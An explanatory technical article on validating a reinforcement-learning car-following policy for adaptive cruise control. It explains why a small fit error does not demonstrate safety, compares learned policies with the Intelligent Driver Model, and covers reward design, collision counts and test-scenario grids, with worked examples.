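# Validating a reinforcement-learning car-following policy on safety, comfort and efficiency

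## Car following, cruise control and policies trained by reward

In car following, a vehicle stays in its lane and adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead. Researchers have modelled this mathematically since at least the 1950s, largely to understand how traffic behaves. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Car-Following Models* that modern cars use the same basic principles in adaptive cruise control (ACC), a driver-assistance system that holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from slower traffic. Bavalatti, Kangralkar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* that radar, laser or camera sensors measure the distance and speed of the car ahead, a control unit calculates the response, and actuators on the throttle and brake carry it out.

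The rule in that chain that turns measurements into an acceleration is called a car-following policy. Engineers can write the rule as a formula or fit it to recordings of human drivers. They can also train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out accelerations in a simulation and adjusts itself to get the highest possible score from a formula its designers chose, called the reward function. Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021), in *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, trained such a policy and published enough of its formulas and settings for others to check the arithmetic. They preferred reward to imitation because human driving can be poor, and a model that imitates it also picks up its faults.

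The obvious way to validate a car-following model fitted to recordings is to check how closely its simulated trajectory matches the recorded one. A policy trained by reward is not trained to match a recorded driver. It may drive differently from the recorded person because it drives worse or because it drives better, and the distance between the two trajectories does not distinguish these cases. Validating the policy therefore requires a handful of measurements of the driving itself.

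### Gap, time to collision and jerk

The policy controls the follower, a car driving behind another car, the leader, in the same lane. The gap is the distance between the leader's rear bumper and the follower's front bumper. For example, the follower might drive at 12 m/s (43 km/h) and the leader at 10 m/s, with a gap of 20 m.

The time gap is this distance minus the small gap that the follower keeps even at a standstill, here 2 m, divided by the follower's speed. At 12 m/s, the remaining 18 m gives a time gap of 1.5 s. Many publications report the time headway instead. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of measures of danger in traffic, defines it as the time until the follower reaches the leader's present position. Measured between bumpers, the headway here is 20 m divided by 12 m/s, or 1.67 s. The difference between the two measures is small at high speed but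 grows as traffic slows, so figures from two studies are comparable only if both handle the standstill gap the same way.

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed, assuming both cars hold their present speeds. If the follower is 20 m behind the leader and closing at 2 m/s, the TTC is 10 s. If the follower is not closing in, the TTC is infinite, even if the gap is only 1 m.

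A related number is the constant deceleration that just avoids a collision with a leader at steady speed. If the follower sheds its closing speed Δv at a constant rate b, it gains Δv²/(2b) metres on the leader before the speeds match. Setting that distance equal to the gap g gives

$$b = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2g}$$

which in the example is 4/40, or 0.1 m/s², a barely noticeable touch of the brake. The 2 in the denominator will matter later.

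Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, in m/s³. A car that goes from steady speed to braking at 2 m/s² over one second has a jerk of −2 m/s³. The same change over a tenth of a second gives a jerk of −20 m/s³, which passengers feel as a jolt. The desired speed is the speed the vehicle should reach and hold when nothing ahead limits it. If the desired speed is 15 m/s (54 km/h), the follower in the example is driving 3 m/s below it.

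### The Intelligent Driver Model

Studies of learned policies need something to compare them with, and the usual choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Its source, dating from 2000, is the work of Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*; Martin Treiber is also a co-author of the 2021 policy. The model sets the follower's acceleration to

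$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{g}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = g_{\min}+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

where v is the follower's speed, g the gap and Δv the closing speed. The five parameters all have an everyday meaning: v₀ is the desired speed, T the desired time gap, g_min the minimum gap at standstill, a the maximum acceleration and b a comfortable deceleration. For German freeways Treiber and colleagues used a desired speed of 120 km/h, a time gap of 1.6 s, an acceleration of 0.73 m/s² and a comfortable deceleration of 1.67 m/s².

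The first two terms in the bracket give the acceleration on an open road, which is greatest from rest and falls to zero at the desired speed. The last term produces braking when the gap is short compared with s*, a target gap that grows with speed and with closing speed. In the example, with a and b both at 2 m/s², a desired speed of 15 m/s and a time gap of 1.5 s, s* is 2 + 18 + 6 = 26 m. The bracket is then 1 − 0.41 − 1.69, and the IDM brakes at 2.2 m/s². This is over twenty times the deceleration needed to avoid a collision, because the IDM also brakes to widen a gap that is shorter than s*.

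The IDM is called "intelligent" because of how it brakes when approaching a standing obstacle at speed. If b_k is the constant deceleration needed to stop in time, the Δv²/(2g) from above, the IDM brakes at roughly b_k²/b, where b is the comfortable deceleration. With b = 2 m/s², a driver who needs 1 m/s² brakes at only 0.5 m/s², which raises the required deceleration, while one who needs 4 m/s² brakes at 8 m/s², which lowers it. In both cases the deceleration moves towards b, and Treiber and colleagues credit this mechanism with making the model collision-free. The formula has no upper limit on braking, so the result holds for a real car only as long as its tyres can deliver the deceleration the formula gives.

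### How a policy learns from reward

Reinforcement learning divides driving into short time steps. At each step the policy takes in a state, a short list of numbers such as speed and gap, and puts out an action, here an acceleration. The simulation moves both cars forward by one step and returns a reward, a single number. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards,

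$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Hart and colleagues set it to 0.95 with a time step of 0.1 s, so a reward about 1.4 s away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward 5 s away counts about 8 per cent as much. A policy trained with this discount gains little from avoiding a problem ten seconds ahead, unless the reward function also rewards the early steps towards avoiding it.

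They trained the policy with an established algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient, which uses two neural networks. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates how good an action is; in the terms of Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2022), in *Vessel-following model for inland waterways based on deep reinforcement learning*, a study that applies the same method to cargo vessels, it approximates the return to expect from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on. Learning repeats a short cycle:

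1. The actor proposes an acceleration, and the program adds some random noise so that it also tries alternatives.
2. The simulation returns the reward and the next state, and the program stores this experience in a memory of up to 100,000 steps.
3. The program draws 32 stored steps at random. For each one it moves the critic's estimate towards the reward received plus 0.95 times the estimated value of the next state.
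4. It shifts the actor's weights slightly in the direction that raises the critic's estimates.

After training, the critic is no longer used and the actor alone controls the car. For car following, the actor of Hart and colleagues has two hidden layers of 32 neurons and roughly 1,200 adjustable parameters, compared with five in the IDM. Nobody can tell from those parameters what the car will do when the leader brakes hard. Hart and colleagues also call the training process "quite unstable". The average reward for car following peaked after about 8,900 simulated episodes of 50 s each, or some 120 hours of driving. A second run with identical settings could well produce a somewhat different policy, so test results apply to the particular network tested and do not automatically carry over to others trained the same way.

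### The policy of Hart, Okhrin and Treiber

Hart and colleagues split the task between two networks. A free-driving policy uses only the car's own speed and acceleration, and aims for the desired speed. A car-following policy also uses the gap and the speed difference to the leader, and aims for a reasonable gap. Each outputs an acceleration, and the car applies the lower of the two. This is normally the free-driving value on an empty road and the car-following value behind a slow leader. Hart and colleagues trained the networks separately with different rewards, and trained the car-following network behind a simulated leader whose speed varied randomly. They did not score the two together during training, so only a test can show how well the handover between them works.

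The policy can choose accelerations from −9 to 2 m/s². The lower limit is roughly the hardest a car can brake on a dry road, and the upper limit is set for comfort. The authors criticize earlier reinforcement-learning policies for using a narrower range that excluded full braking, which made them unfit for emergencies. The policy chooses a new acceleration every 0.1 s, and the simulated car applies it immediately, with no engine or brake lag.

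The free-driving reward at each step is a speed term plus 0.004 times a jerk term. The speed term is v/15 up to the desired speed of 15 m/s, and zero above it. It is 0.8 at 12 m/s and 1 at 15 m/s, but at 15.1 m/s it is 0, the same as for a stationary car. The jerk term is −(jerk/2)², where 2 m/s³ is the assumed comfort limit.

For car following the reward has three parts:

$$r = r_{\text{safe}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{gap}} + 0.004\,r_{\text{jerk}}$$

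The gap term peaks at 1 when the gap equals the minimum gap of 2 m plus the follower's speed times the desired time gap of 1.5 s. At 12 m/s the best gap is therefore 20 m, as in the example. Below 20 m the term falls along a bell curve, to 0.61 at 10 m and 0.14 at zero. Above 20 m it soon changes to a linear decline that reaches zero at 184 m. This slope is deliberately gentle, because a steep one would reward the follower for racing up to the leader, while a gentle one leaves it time to slow early. At a steady 12 m/s with the same parameters, the IDM keeps a gap about 30 per cent larger than 20 m, because its open-road term still accelerates the car and the braking term has to balance it. A comparison of the two therefore has to allow for different gaps at equal settings.

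The safety term is zero as long as the "kinematic deceleration" b_kin stays at or below a comfortable 2 m/s². Beyond that it is

$$r_{\text{safe}} = -\tanh\left(\frac{b_{\text{kin}}-2}{9}\right)$$

so it sinks towards −1 as the situation becomes hopeless. Hart and colleagues describe b_kin as the minimum deceleration necessary to avoid a collision, but the formula in their preprint is the closing speed squared divided by the gap. That is twice the constant deceleration actually needed. The correct expression has a 2 in the denominator, as the derivation above shows, and both the original IDM paper and *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* include it.

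The error may be only in the printed text. If the training code shares it, the penalty starts when the follower needs to brake at 1 m/s², half the value in the parameter table. For a car approaching a standing leader at 15 m/s, the penalty would begin 112.5 m away instead of 56 m. This errs on the side of caution because it rewards earlier braking. But a reader who relies on the stated "comfortable deceleration" of 2 m/s² would misjudge what the policy learned, and anyone who reuses b_kin to measure danger in a test would report twice the deceleration actually required in every situation.

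The reward's weights favour building up braking over about a second, even in an emergency. Going from full acceleration to full braking within one time step is a jerk of 110 m/s³ and incurs a penalty of 12.1 points, about the same as twelve steps of the worst possible safety penalty. Spreading the change evenly over eleven steps reduces the penalty to 1.1 points. Whether braking this gradually is safe depends on the gap, and the reward contains no separate penalty for a collision. The group's later work returned to reward design. *Towards robust car-following based on deep reinforcement learning* (2024), a journal article, reports that conventional designs can encourage aggressive behaviour when approaching other vehicles. In his doctoral thesis, *Robustness of reinforcement learning based autonomous driving technologies*, Hart (2025) suggests building time to collision into the objective.

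Hart and colleagues begin their validation by setting aside the usual error measures. They write that the goal is "to check if the driving style is safe, effective, and comfortable". The total reward cannot show this, because training maximised it and a high value is therefore expected. Good steps can also offset bad ones in the sum: two steps at the ideal gap earn 1 point, enough to cancel one step of near-certain collision. Each property therefore needs its own test, in metres, seconds and m/s³. The safety tests check whether the follower stops in time when the leader brakes as hard as it can, and how small the gap and the time to collision become. The comfort tests measure acceleration and jerk. The efficiency tests check whether the car reaches and holds its desired speed, whether it follows at the intended time gap, and whether a small change of speed at the front of a long line of such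 cars fades or grows towards the back.

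## What a small fit error does and does not show

Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that its simulated trajectory comes close to a recorded one. The remaining difference is the fit error. Researchers usually judge formulas such as the IDM by this error, and many studies of learned policies also report it, including the one by Hart and colleagues.

### How calibration works

A recording suitable for calibration gives the speeds of the leader and the follower and the gap between them, typically ten times a second. The procedure replaces the recorded follower with the model:

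1. The simulated follower starts at the recorded gap and speed.
2. The leader moves exactly as recorded. At each time step the model computes an acceleration from the simulated gap and speeds, and the simulation updates them.
3. A formula combines the differences between the simulated and recorded gaps, or speeds, into one number.
4. An optimisation program changes the parameters and repeats the run until that number stops falling.

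The analyst therefore has to choose the quantity to compare, the error formula and the optimisation algorithm, the three choices listed in *Modeling car-following behavior on urban expressways in Shanghai* (2018). The algorithm is often a genetic algorithm, which simulates a population of parameter sets, keeps the better ones, and recombines and randomly alters them to form the next generation. *A car-following model with behavioural adaptation to road geometry* (2025) used 100 parameter sets and up to 10,000 generations.

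The simplest error formula is the mean squared error of the gap,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat g_i-g_i)^2$$

where g is the recorded gap, ĝ the simulated gap and N the number of time steps. Its unit is m², so the square root gives a typical error in metres. Dividing by the size of the recorded gaps gives a relative error, the normalised root mean square error:

$$\text{NRMSE}_g = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i(\hat g_i-g_i)^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}}$$

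The same formula works for speed. Hart and colleagues used a third version, the sum of squared differences between the logarithms of the gaps:

$$\text{SSE}(\ln g) = \sum_i(\ln \hat g_i-\ln g_i)^2$$

These formulas weight errors differently. The squared error is 4 m² whether the simulated gap is 22 m where the driver kept 20 m, or 4 m where the driver kept 2 m. The logarithmic version weights the second error about 53 times as heavily. This weighting can distort a calibration on congested traffic, where gaps become very small. *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (2025) suggests that its normalised gap error may have pulled all its models towards fitting the smallest gaps, and so made them look alike.

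A small gap error over a whole run is better evidence of a good fit than a small speed error. Suppose the simulated follower drives 0.5 m/s too fast for ten seconds and then matches the recorded speed. The speed error returns to zero, but the gap stays 5 m too short. Calibrating on speed alone can therefore produce inaccurate gaps, while keeping the gap accurate over the whole run requires roughly the right speeds. *Calibrating microscopic car following models* (2020) confirmed this with three models and data from six ACC vehicles. *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014) had already found that calibrating on gaps over whole trajectories was more robust than calibrating on speeds or accelerations.

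Because the literature gave contradictory advice on error functions, Punzo, Zheng and Montanino (2021), in *About calibration of car-following dynamics of automated and human-driven vehicles*, tested all those then in use, plus some new ones, on two car-following models, two ACC algorithms and four datasets. They ranked the functions partly by Pareto efficiency, where a result is efficient if no other result improves one error without worsening another. The ranking was consistent across the experiments. Later work applies their guideline in slightly different ways. *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025) fits the gap alone, on the grounds that fitting speed leaves the gap undetermined. *A car-following model with behavioural adaptation to road geometry* combines the normalised errors of gap and speed.

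Comparing error figures also requires knowing how many trajectories shared one set of parameters. *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following law from multi-source trajectory data* (2026) calibrates each model twice, once with common parameters for a whole dataset and once separately for each trajectory. Separate calibration cannot increase the error, because the common parameters are still available for every trajectory.

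### A closer fit with more collisions

All this makes error figures comparable between studies, but they still do not measure safety. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) show this most clearly in *FollowNet*, a benchmark of more than 80,000 car-following events from five public driving datasets. They trained or calibrated five models on 70 per cent of the events and kept 15 per cent for testing. One part of the data, DAS1, comes from instrumented cars in a US trial of vehicle communication and has 16,658 events, about 2,499 of them for testing.

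| Model | Mean squared gap error (m²) | Typical gap error (m) | Test events with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazis-Herman-Rothery formula | 550 | 23 | 0 |
| IDM | 369 | 19 | 0 |
| Reinforcement-learning policy | 199 | 14 | 0 |
| Neural network with memory (LSTM) | 71 | 8 | 274 (11.0%) |
| Plain neural network | 56 | 7 | 291 (11.6%) |

The plain neural network has less than a sixth of the IDM's squared error, but it runs into the leader in more than one event in nine. The percentages here come from the counts. The published table gives the network's collision rate as 116.44%, but that figure is a rate per thousand. *MetaFollower* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, labels the same kind of column correctly.

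A simulated car can hit its leader and still have a small squared error. Suppose a driver creeps up to 1.5 m behind a stopped leader, and the simulated car ends up at −0.5 m, which is a collision. The squared error is 4 m². If a driver on the open road keeps a gap of 25 m and the simulated car keeps a cautious 45 m, the squared error is 400 m², a hundred times as much, though the larger gap endangers nobody. Chen and colleagues trained the plain network to minimise the squared gap error, which is calculated the same way whether the simulated gap is positive or negative. The logarithmic error is at least undefined for a gap of zero or less.

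The reinforcement-learning policy in the table was also trained to match recorded gaps, but its reward included a penalty for collisions. It had no collisions on any dataset. On the highD data from German motorways, it had the worst fit of the five models, with a squared error of 42 m² against 24 m² for the plain network, but the plain network collided in 75 of about 1,881 events.

A small error does not imply collisions either. On the Lyft data, the plain network had a quarter of the IDM's squared error, and neither model collided. The final model in *MetaFollower*, a network that continually adjusts the parameters of an IDM, had the smallest gap error in its comparison and no collisions. In the same comparison, a network trained only on a few recordings from each test driver fitted slightly better than the IDM but collided 34 times. The fit error does not show which models collide, but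 counting collisions takes only one extra line of code.

Even the zeros in the table are weak evidence of how a model would handle an emergency. The leaders in these tests replay recorded everyday driving, so a model can follow them for thousands of events without encountering one that brakes at full force.

### What everyday recordings leave open

In *How do human factors affect the explanatory power of driver models*, Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues (2026) take the criticism further. They first object to pooling the errors from all trajectories and comparing the distributions or averages. They calibrated five versions of the IDM on each of 109 trajectories from the United States, Germany and Japan. The five versions had very similar pooled error distributions, but their errors differed when compared trajectory by trajectory. The new version they propose fitted best on 57 trajectories and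 worst on 3, while the original IDM fitted best on 10 and worst on 44.

Pooling hides such differences because some trajectories are much harder to reproduce than others. If one model has errors of 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent on four trajectories, and another has 6, 12, 22 and 42 per cent, the two distributions overlap almost completely, even though the first model has the smaller error on every trajectory. Comparing models on the same trajectory before combining the results avoids this problem. Punzo and colleagues subtract the smallest error any model achieved on a trajectory from each model's error, then divide by the difference between the median error and the smallest. The best model then scores 0 and the median model 1, whether the trajectory was easy or hard. Comparing results trajectory by trajectory also makes sense for any other measurement when a learned policy and the IDM follow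 the same leaders.

The researchers also challenge the assumption that a model which fits normal driving will behave realistically when things go wrong. They built 800 variants of the IDM family by adding human limitations and habits, such as delayed perception, misjudged distances and attention to several vehicles ahead. They tested each variant, over wide ranges of its parameters, behind a leader that braked at a constant 9 m/s² to a standstill, and discarded the variants that never collided. A test of a cruise controller would do the opposite, but this criterion is reasonable here because human drivers do crash, and a model of them for safety studies must be able to crash too.

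The more telling test used calibrated parameters and recorded leaders. Most of the calibrated models averaged at least one rear-end collision per 1,000 km, about ten thousand times the rate on the Italian motorways used for comparison. The variants that considered up to three vehicles ahead did worst. In the family built on the study's new version, this feature reduced the calibration error by 20 per cent with only two extra parameters, but it raised collision rates roughly tenfold. Punzo and colleagues suggest a plausible mechanism. The model averages the spacing over several vehicles, so when a car further ahead pulls away, the average grows and the follower reacts as if it had more room than it does.

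They conclude that accuracy in normal driving and realistic behaviour in critical situations trade off against each other, because the parameters that most affect the fit, especially constant errors in judging speed and distance, are also the ones most closely linked to collisions. This overlap makes a conflict likely but does not prove one, since two goals can depend on the same parameter and still favour the same value. Measuring the trade-off would require optimising for both goals together, which they leave to future work. The finding also concerns models with built-in human error, so it does not transfer directly to a policy that receives exact gaps and speeds.

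Everyday driving recordings contain practically no collisions and few close calls, so the fit error of any model fitted to them hardly depends on how the model would behave in those situations.

### The policy of Hart and colleagues against a calibrated IDM

Hart and colleagues did not aim to minimise error, but they report one comparison of fit, using data from experiments with a line of cars on urban and peripheral arterials in Naples. They calibrated the IDM to the first follower by minimising the squared log-gap error. They then put the resulting parameters into the reward function, trained a policy behind artificial leaders and ran it behind the recorded leader. The policy's error was 389 and the IDM's was 418.

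This result is surprising, because the calibration adjusted the IDM to minimise exactly this number, while the policy used the recording only through five parameters. It shows that those parameters carry much of the driver's style into the reward function. The difference is modest, though. The errors are sums of squares, so the policy's typical relative error is about 3.5 per cent smaller than the IDM's. If the IDM were typically off by 20 per cent, the policy would be off by 19.3 per cent. The comparison also covers only one follower. If results vary as much between trajectories as they did in the 2026 study, another driver could easily reverse the order.

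The calibrated parameters deserve more attention than the error. The desired speed was 33.7 m/s (121 km/h), which is implausible for an urban arterial. This happened because the data come from a platoon experiment, where each driver follows the car ahead and the leader's speed limits the follower's. The recording therefore can't show how fast a follower would have driven on an empty road, only that the driver was willing to go as fast as the leader.

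In the IDM formula, the desired speed v₀ enters only through the term (v/v₀)⁴, which is tiny when the car drives well below v₀. With the calibrated time gap of 0.83 s and minimum gap of 4.9 m, the IDM at a steady 12 m/s keeps a gap of 15.3 m if the desired speed is 25 m/s, and 14.9 m if it is 50 m/s. Doubling the desired speed changes the gap by less than 40 cm, which a change of about 0.03 s in the time gap would offset. The fit error is nearly constant over that whole range, so the optimisation program can stop at almost any desired speed within it.

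Other researchers limit the problem by restricting the search. Punzo and colleagues cap the desired speed at 10 m/s above the highest recorded speed, and *A car-following model with behavioural adaptation to road geometry* uses the same cap. These caps keep the value plausible, but they are assumptions and add no information about the driver. The parameter can only be estimated from stretches of free driving or chosen by the designer.

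A policy trained with this value would be rewarded for accelerating to 121 km/h as soon as the road ahead is clear. Its fit error behind the Naples leader would not show this.

The recording determines the calibrated time gap far better, but that value describes one driver who followed closely. With its usual settings, the policy aims for a gap of 20 m at 12 m/s, where this driver kept about 15 m. Measured against the recording, the policy's gap would count as wrong by a third at every such moment, only because the policy leaves more room.

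### Where fit is the right test

Some models have to reproduce human driving, including its faults. A simulation that predicts queues at a planned junction needs simulated drivers that keep the same gaps as real drivers. If they all drove better than people do, the prediction would be wrong. For such a model, a small fit error on recordings not used in calibration is direct evidence of quality.

Even then, a small gap error may not be enough to validate a model. *Calibrating microscopic traffic models with macroscopic data* (2024) points out that models calibrated driver by driver can still fail to reproduce the traffic patterns those drivers form together. In *Is calibration of car-following model on spacing enough for autonomous vehicles?*, Zheng, Makridis and Kouvelas (2022) caution that a model of a car with ACC can fit the gap well and still have the wrong response time or amplify disturbances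 differently from the real system. They propose fitting several properties at once.

Fit is also the right test for a policy meant to drive like a person. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with the same algorithm as Hart and colleagues, but rewarded them for small deviations from recorded drivers, on the grounds that passengers trust a car that drives in a familiar way and other road users can predict it. The study used 100 recordings from each of 20 drivers in Shanghai, 70 for training and 30 for testing. The best policy had normalised errors of 18 per cent for the gap and 5 per cent for speed, lower than those of several other learned models and the IDM. It was rewarded for matching speed, with an assumed reaction time of one second, yet it matched the gaps better than a policy rewarded for matching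 gaps. The advice to calibrate on gaps, which is based on work with conventional models, may therefore not apply to choosing a reward.

The comparison somewhat favours the learned policies. Zhu and colleagues saved the version of each policy with the smallest sum of training and test errors, so the test recordings influenced the choice. Errors on other drivers' recordings are a useful supplement because they measure how far a policy's imitation of one person extends to another. Policies trained on drivers with an aggressive style had a mean gap error of 20 per cent on other aggressive drivers and 24 per cent on conservative ones.

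A small fit error does not show that a policy is safe. Zhu and colleagues limited their policies to accelerations between −3 and 3 m/s², based on recordings in which the hardest braking was 3.65 m/s². The limit has almost no effect on fit, because the drivers hardly ever exceeded it, but it prevents the policy from making an emergency stop. The researchers say that their approach does not deal with absolute safety and that a separate collision-avoidance system must handle it.

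## Choosing the driving scenarios for the tests

A test scenario specifies the starting speeds and gap, and what the leader or other vehicles then do. Testing can reveal a policy's failures only in the situations the test includes, so the choice of scenarios matters as much as the choice of measurements. Everyday recordings contain almost no emergencies, so a tester has to construct them.

### Eight basic scenarios

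A minimum set for car following looks like this:

| Scenario | What happens | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Free acceleration | The car starts from rest on an empty road | Settling below the desired speed, or overshooting it |
| Approach to a standing vehicle | The follower drives at its desired speed towards a stationary car far ahead | Late, hard braking, or stopping much too early |
| Steady following | The leader holds a constant speed | A wrong gap, or a speed that keeps oscillating |
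| Stop-and-go | The leader stops and restarts repeatedly | Creeping too close at standstill, or jerky restarts |
| Full braking | The leader brakes as hard as it can to a standstill | A collision |
| Cut-in | A car from the next lane moves into the gap | Braking too little, or far too hard |
| Cut-out | The leader changes lane and reveals a stopped vehicle | A slow response to a sudden jump in closing speed |
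| Leader speeding away | The leader accelerates beyond the follower's desired speed | Chasing the leader above the desired speed |

Hart and colleagues put six of the eight into a single run. The follower starts 200 m behind a standing car, accelerates to 15 m/s and comes to a stop behind it. At 30 s the leader drives off. At 46 s, when the follower has almost settled at its intended gap, the leader brakes at 9 m/s² to a standstill. Milder speed changes follow, and at 88 s the leader exceeds 15 m/s and pulls away. This is efficient, but it tests full braking from only one speed and one gap.

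Even the free acceleration at the start tests both of the policy's networks. When there is no leader within 200 m, the car-following network still runs, with its gap input fixed at 200 m, and the car applies the lower of the two networks' accelerations. If the car-following network has learned to output too little acceleration at that gap, the car will never reach its desired speed, however well the free-driving network works.

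The two missing scenarios, cut-in and cut-out, are the ones in which the gap changes suddenly. This never happened in training, because every episode began with a gap of 120 m and had the same leader throughout. Short gaps arose only from the policy's own driving or the leader's braking.

A cut-in can reveal overreaction as well as danger. If a car moves in 8 m ahead of a follower and both are driving at 12 m/s, the gap is not closing and the follower has no need to react urgently. But with the settings used earlier, the IDM has a target gap of 20 m and gives a deceleration of 11.3 m/s², more than the tyres can deliver. The learned policy's reward encourages a gentler response, because the safety penalty is zero at equal speeds and the gap term is still about half its maximum. A well-trained policy should therefore ease off and drop back, but whether it does depends on how often it visited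 such states in training.

The difficulty of a cut-out depends mainly on speed and on how late the leader leaves the lane. A follower at 15 m/s with a time gap of 1.5 s drives 24.5 m behind its leader. If the leader, which is 4.5 m long, swerves one second before reaching a stopped car, the follower has 44 m to stop, which requires constant braking at 2.6 m/s². At 30 m/s (108 km/h) with the same time gap, it has 81.5 m and must brake at 5.5 m/s². Passing the test at city speeds is therefore weak evidence that the policy is safe on the motorway.

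### From a scenario to a grid

In safety engineering, a functional scenario is a driving situation described in words, such as "a car cuts in". The French transport directorate has published a list of functional scenarios for safety demonstrations (DGITM, 2025). To run one in a simulation, the tester names the quantities that can vary, gives each a range, and picks values within those ranges. Each combination of values is a concrete test.

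For the cut-in, the important quantities are the closing speed and the gap just after the lane change. If the other car holds its speed, the formula Δv²/(2g) gives the constant deceleration needed to avoid a collision, in m/s²:

| Gap after the cut-in | Closing at 2 m/s | Closing at 5 m/s | Closing at 8 m/s | Closing at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 0.8 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 20.0 |
| 5 m | 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.4 | 10.0 |
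| 10 m | 0.2 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 20 m | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

With a braking limit of 9 m/s², no policy can avoid three of the sixteen collisions. Working this out before the test avoids blaming the policy for those three, or quoting a collision rate that depends mostly on how many unavoidable collisions the grid contains.

The grid should cover every variable the policy observes. The car-following network of Hart and colleagues observes the follower's speed and acceleration, the speed difference and the gap. Because the network has no memory, a tester can simulate a cut-in by starting from the unusual combination of these four values that it creates. The follower's acceleration is easy to forget, but a car that is accelerating at 2 m/s² when the leader brakes is worse off than one that is coasting, especially if the policy avoids abrupt changes.

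The policy's four inputs do not include the leader's acceleration. After one time step, the leader is 0.9 m/s slower under full braking and 0.2 m/s slower under gentle braking at 2 m/s². The policy has to infer an emergency from these speed differences as they grow, so the grid for the braking scenario needs several leader decelerations, including moderate ones.

Five speeds, six gaps, five leader decelerations and three starting accelerations make 450 runs. At 20 s each, they require 90,000 evaluations of a very small network, which an ordinary computer completes in seconds. Adding another variable with five values would multiply the number of runs by five. For large problems, automated searches concentrate the runs where failures are likely. For a car following one leader, a plain grid is small enough to run in full, so there is little reason to test full braking only once.

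### The random leader used in training

A tester also needs to know what the policy met in training. Hart and colleagues generated the training leader's speed with an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a constant pull towards an average. In steps of Δt = 0.1 s, the leader's speed changes according to

$$v_{n+1} = v_n + \theta(\mu - v_n)\,\Delta t + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\,Z_n$$

where Z is a fresh random number from the standard normal distribution at every step. The average speed μ is 7.5 m/s, the strength of the pull θ is 0.132 per second, and the size of the random changes σ is 3.847 m/s^1.5. After generating a whole episode, the program clips all speeds to between 0 and 16.6 m/s (60 km/h).

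Without clipping, the speeds would spread around the average with a standard deviation of σ/√(2θ), also about 7.5 m/s. About 16 per cent would be negative and 11 per cent would exceed the upper limit. Clipping turns these into periods at a standstill and at exactly 16.6 m/s, so the policy is also trained on stopping and on leaders that drive faster than its desired speed of 15 m/s.

Hart and colleagues describe the parameters as reflecting the kinematics of real leaders. That is reasonable for the range of speeds but not for the accelerations. The random part of each speed change has a standard deviation of 3.847 × √0.1, or 1.22 m/s, which over a 0.1 s step gives an acceleration with a standard deviation of about 12 m/s². Before clipping, the random part alone slows the leader by more than the physical limit of 9 m/s² in nearly one step out of four. In the most critical situation that Hart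 and colleagues found in their tests with leaders recorded in Naples, the leader braked at about 6 m/s².

This may help explain why the policy copes with full braking, although sustained braking is much rarer in training than a single violent step. Successive random changes are independent and largely cancel out, so the leader's acceleration averaged over five seconds has a standard deviation of only about 1.3 m/s². A training leader at 15 m/s has roughly a 1 in 800 chance of being at a standstill 1.7 s later, as it would be after full braking. Some 120 hours of simulated driving still include dozens of such stops.

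The jitter could also do harm. Full braking first appears as a speed drop of 0.9 m/s in one step. That is smaller than the typical random change in training, where such drops often reversed a moment later. A penalty on jerk further discourages the policy from reacting fully to them. The policy may have learned to avoid crashing when the car ahead brakes hard, but to respond with some delay to the first tenths of a second of braking.

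The process also limits what can be concluded from the tests. The lead vehicle in training never drove faster than 60 km/h, so a run at 120 km/h would test how the network extrapolates.

### Test leaders that differ from the training leader

A policy can do well behind familiar leaders because it has adapted to how they drive. Testing whether it has learned to follow vehicles more generally requires leaders that behave differently. The designed speed profile and the recorded Naples leaders meet this requirement, but one of the tests by Hart and colleagues does not, because it puts five followers behind a new random leader generated by the same process used in training.

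However, recorded leaders are a poor choice for training. *Towards robust car-following based on deep reinforcement learning*, the group's 2024 article, compared training on real driving data with training behind random leaders. Training on real data could produce policies that collided in safety-critical situations, while the policy trained behind random leaders had no accidents, even when the leader braked fully. The group tested this policy's robustness with several versions of the reward and behind leaders qualitatively different from those in training.

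In his thesis, Hart extends the finding to obstacle avoidance, and to simulated training environments that merely resemble natural driving. He attributes the failures to the "curse of rarity", meaning that critical situations are so infrequent in natural driving that a policy hardly learns from them. He therefore deliberately makes them more frequent in training. This also changes how to interpret a test. Full braking differs from what a policy encounters when trained on recordings, but it is closer to the training data of a policy trained on synthetic emergencies. To test the second policy on something unfamiliar, the tester needs other situations, such as a cut-in.

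The 2024 article reports that conventional rewards encourage aggressive approaches. If a policy is rewarded for reaching the target gap soon, it gains by driving fast towards a distant vehicle and braking late. A test can reveal this behaviour if the follower approaches a standing or slow vehicle from 200 m and the tester records when braking begins and how hard it becomes. Recorded lead-vehicle data rarely include such an approach, and a test that starts with the follower already at its target gap would miss the behaviour.

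Recordings have other problems besides rarity. In *Modified DDPG car-following model with a real-world human driving experience* (2021), an agent trained only on stored human driving failed to learn the task, probably because the recordings contain only the accelerations people chose, so the critic has to extrapolate to estimate what would have followed from any other. An agent trained only in simulation, behind random Ornstein-Uhlenbeck leaders, could try the alternatives.

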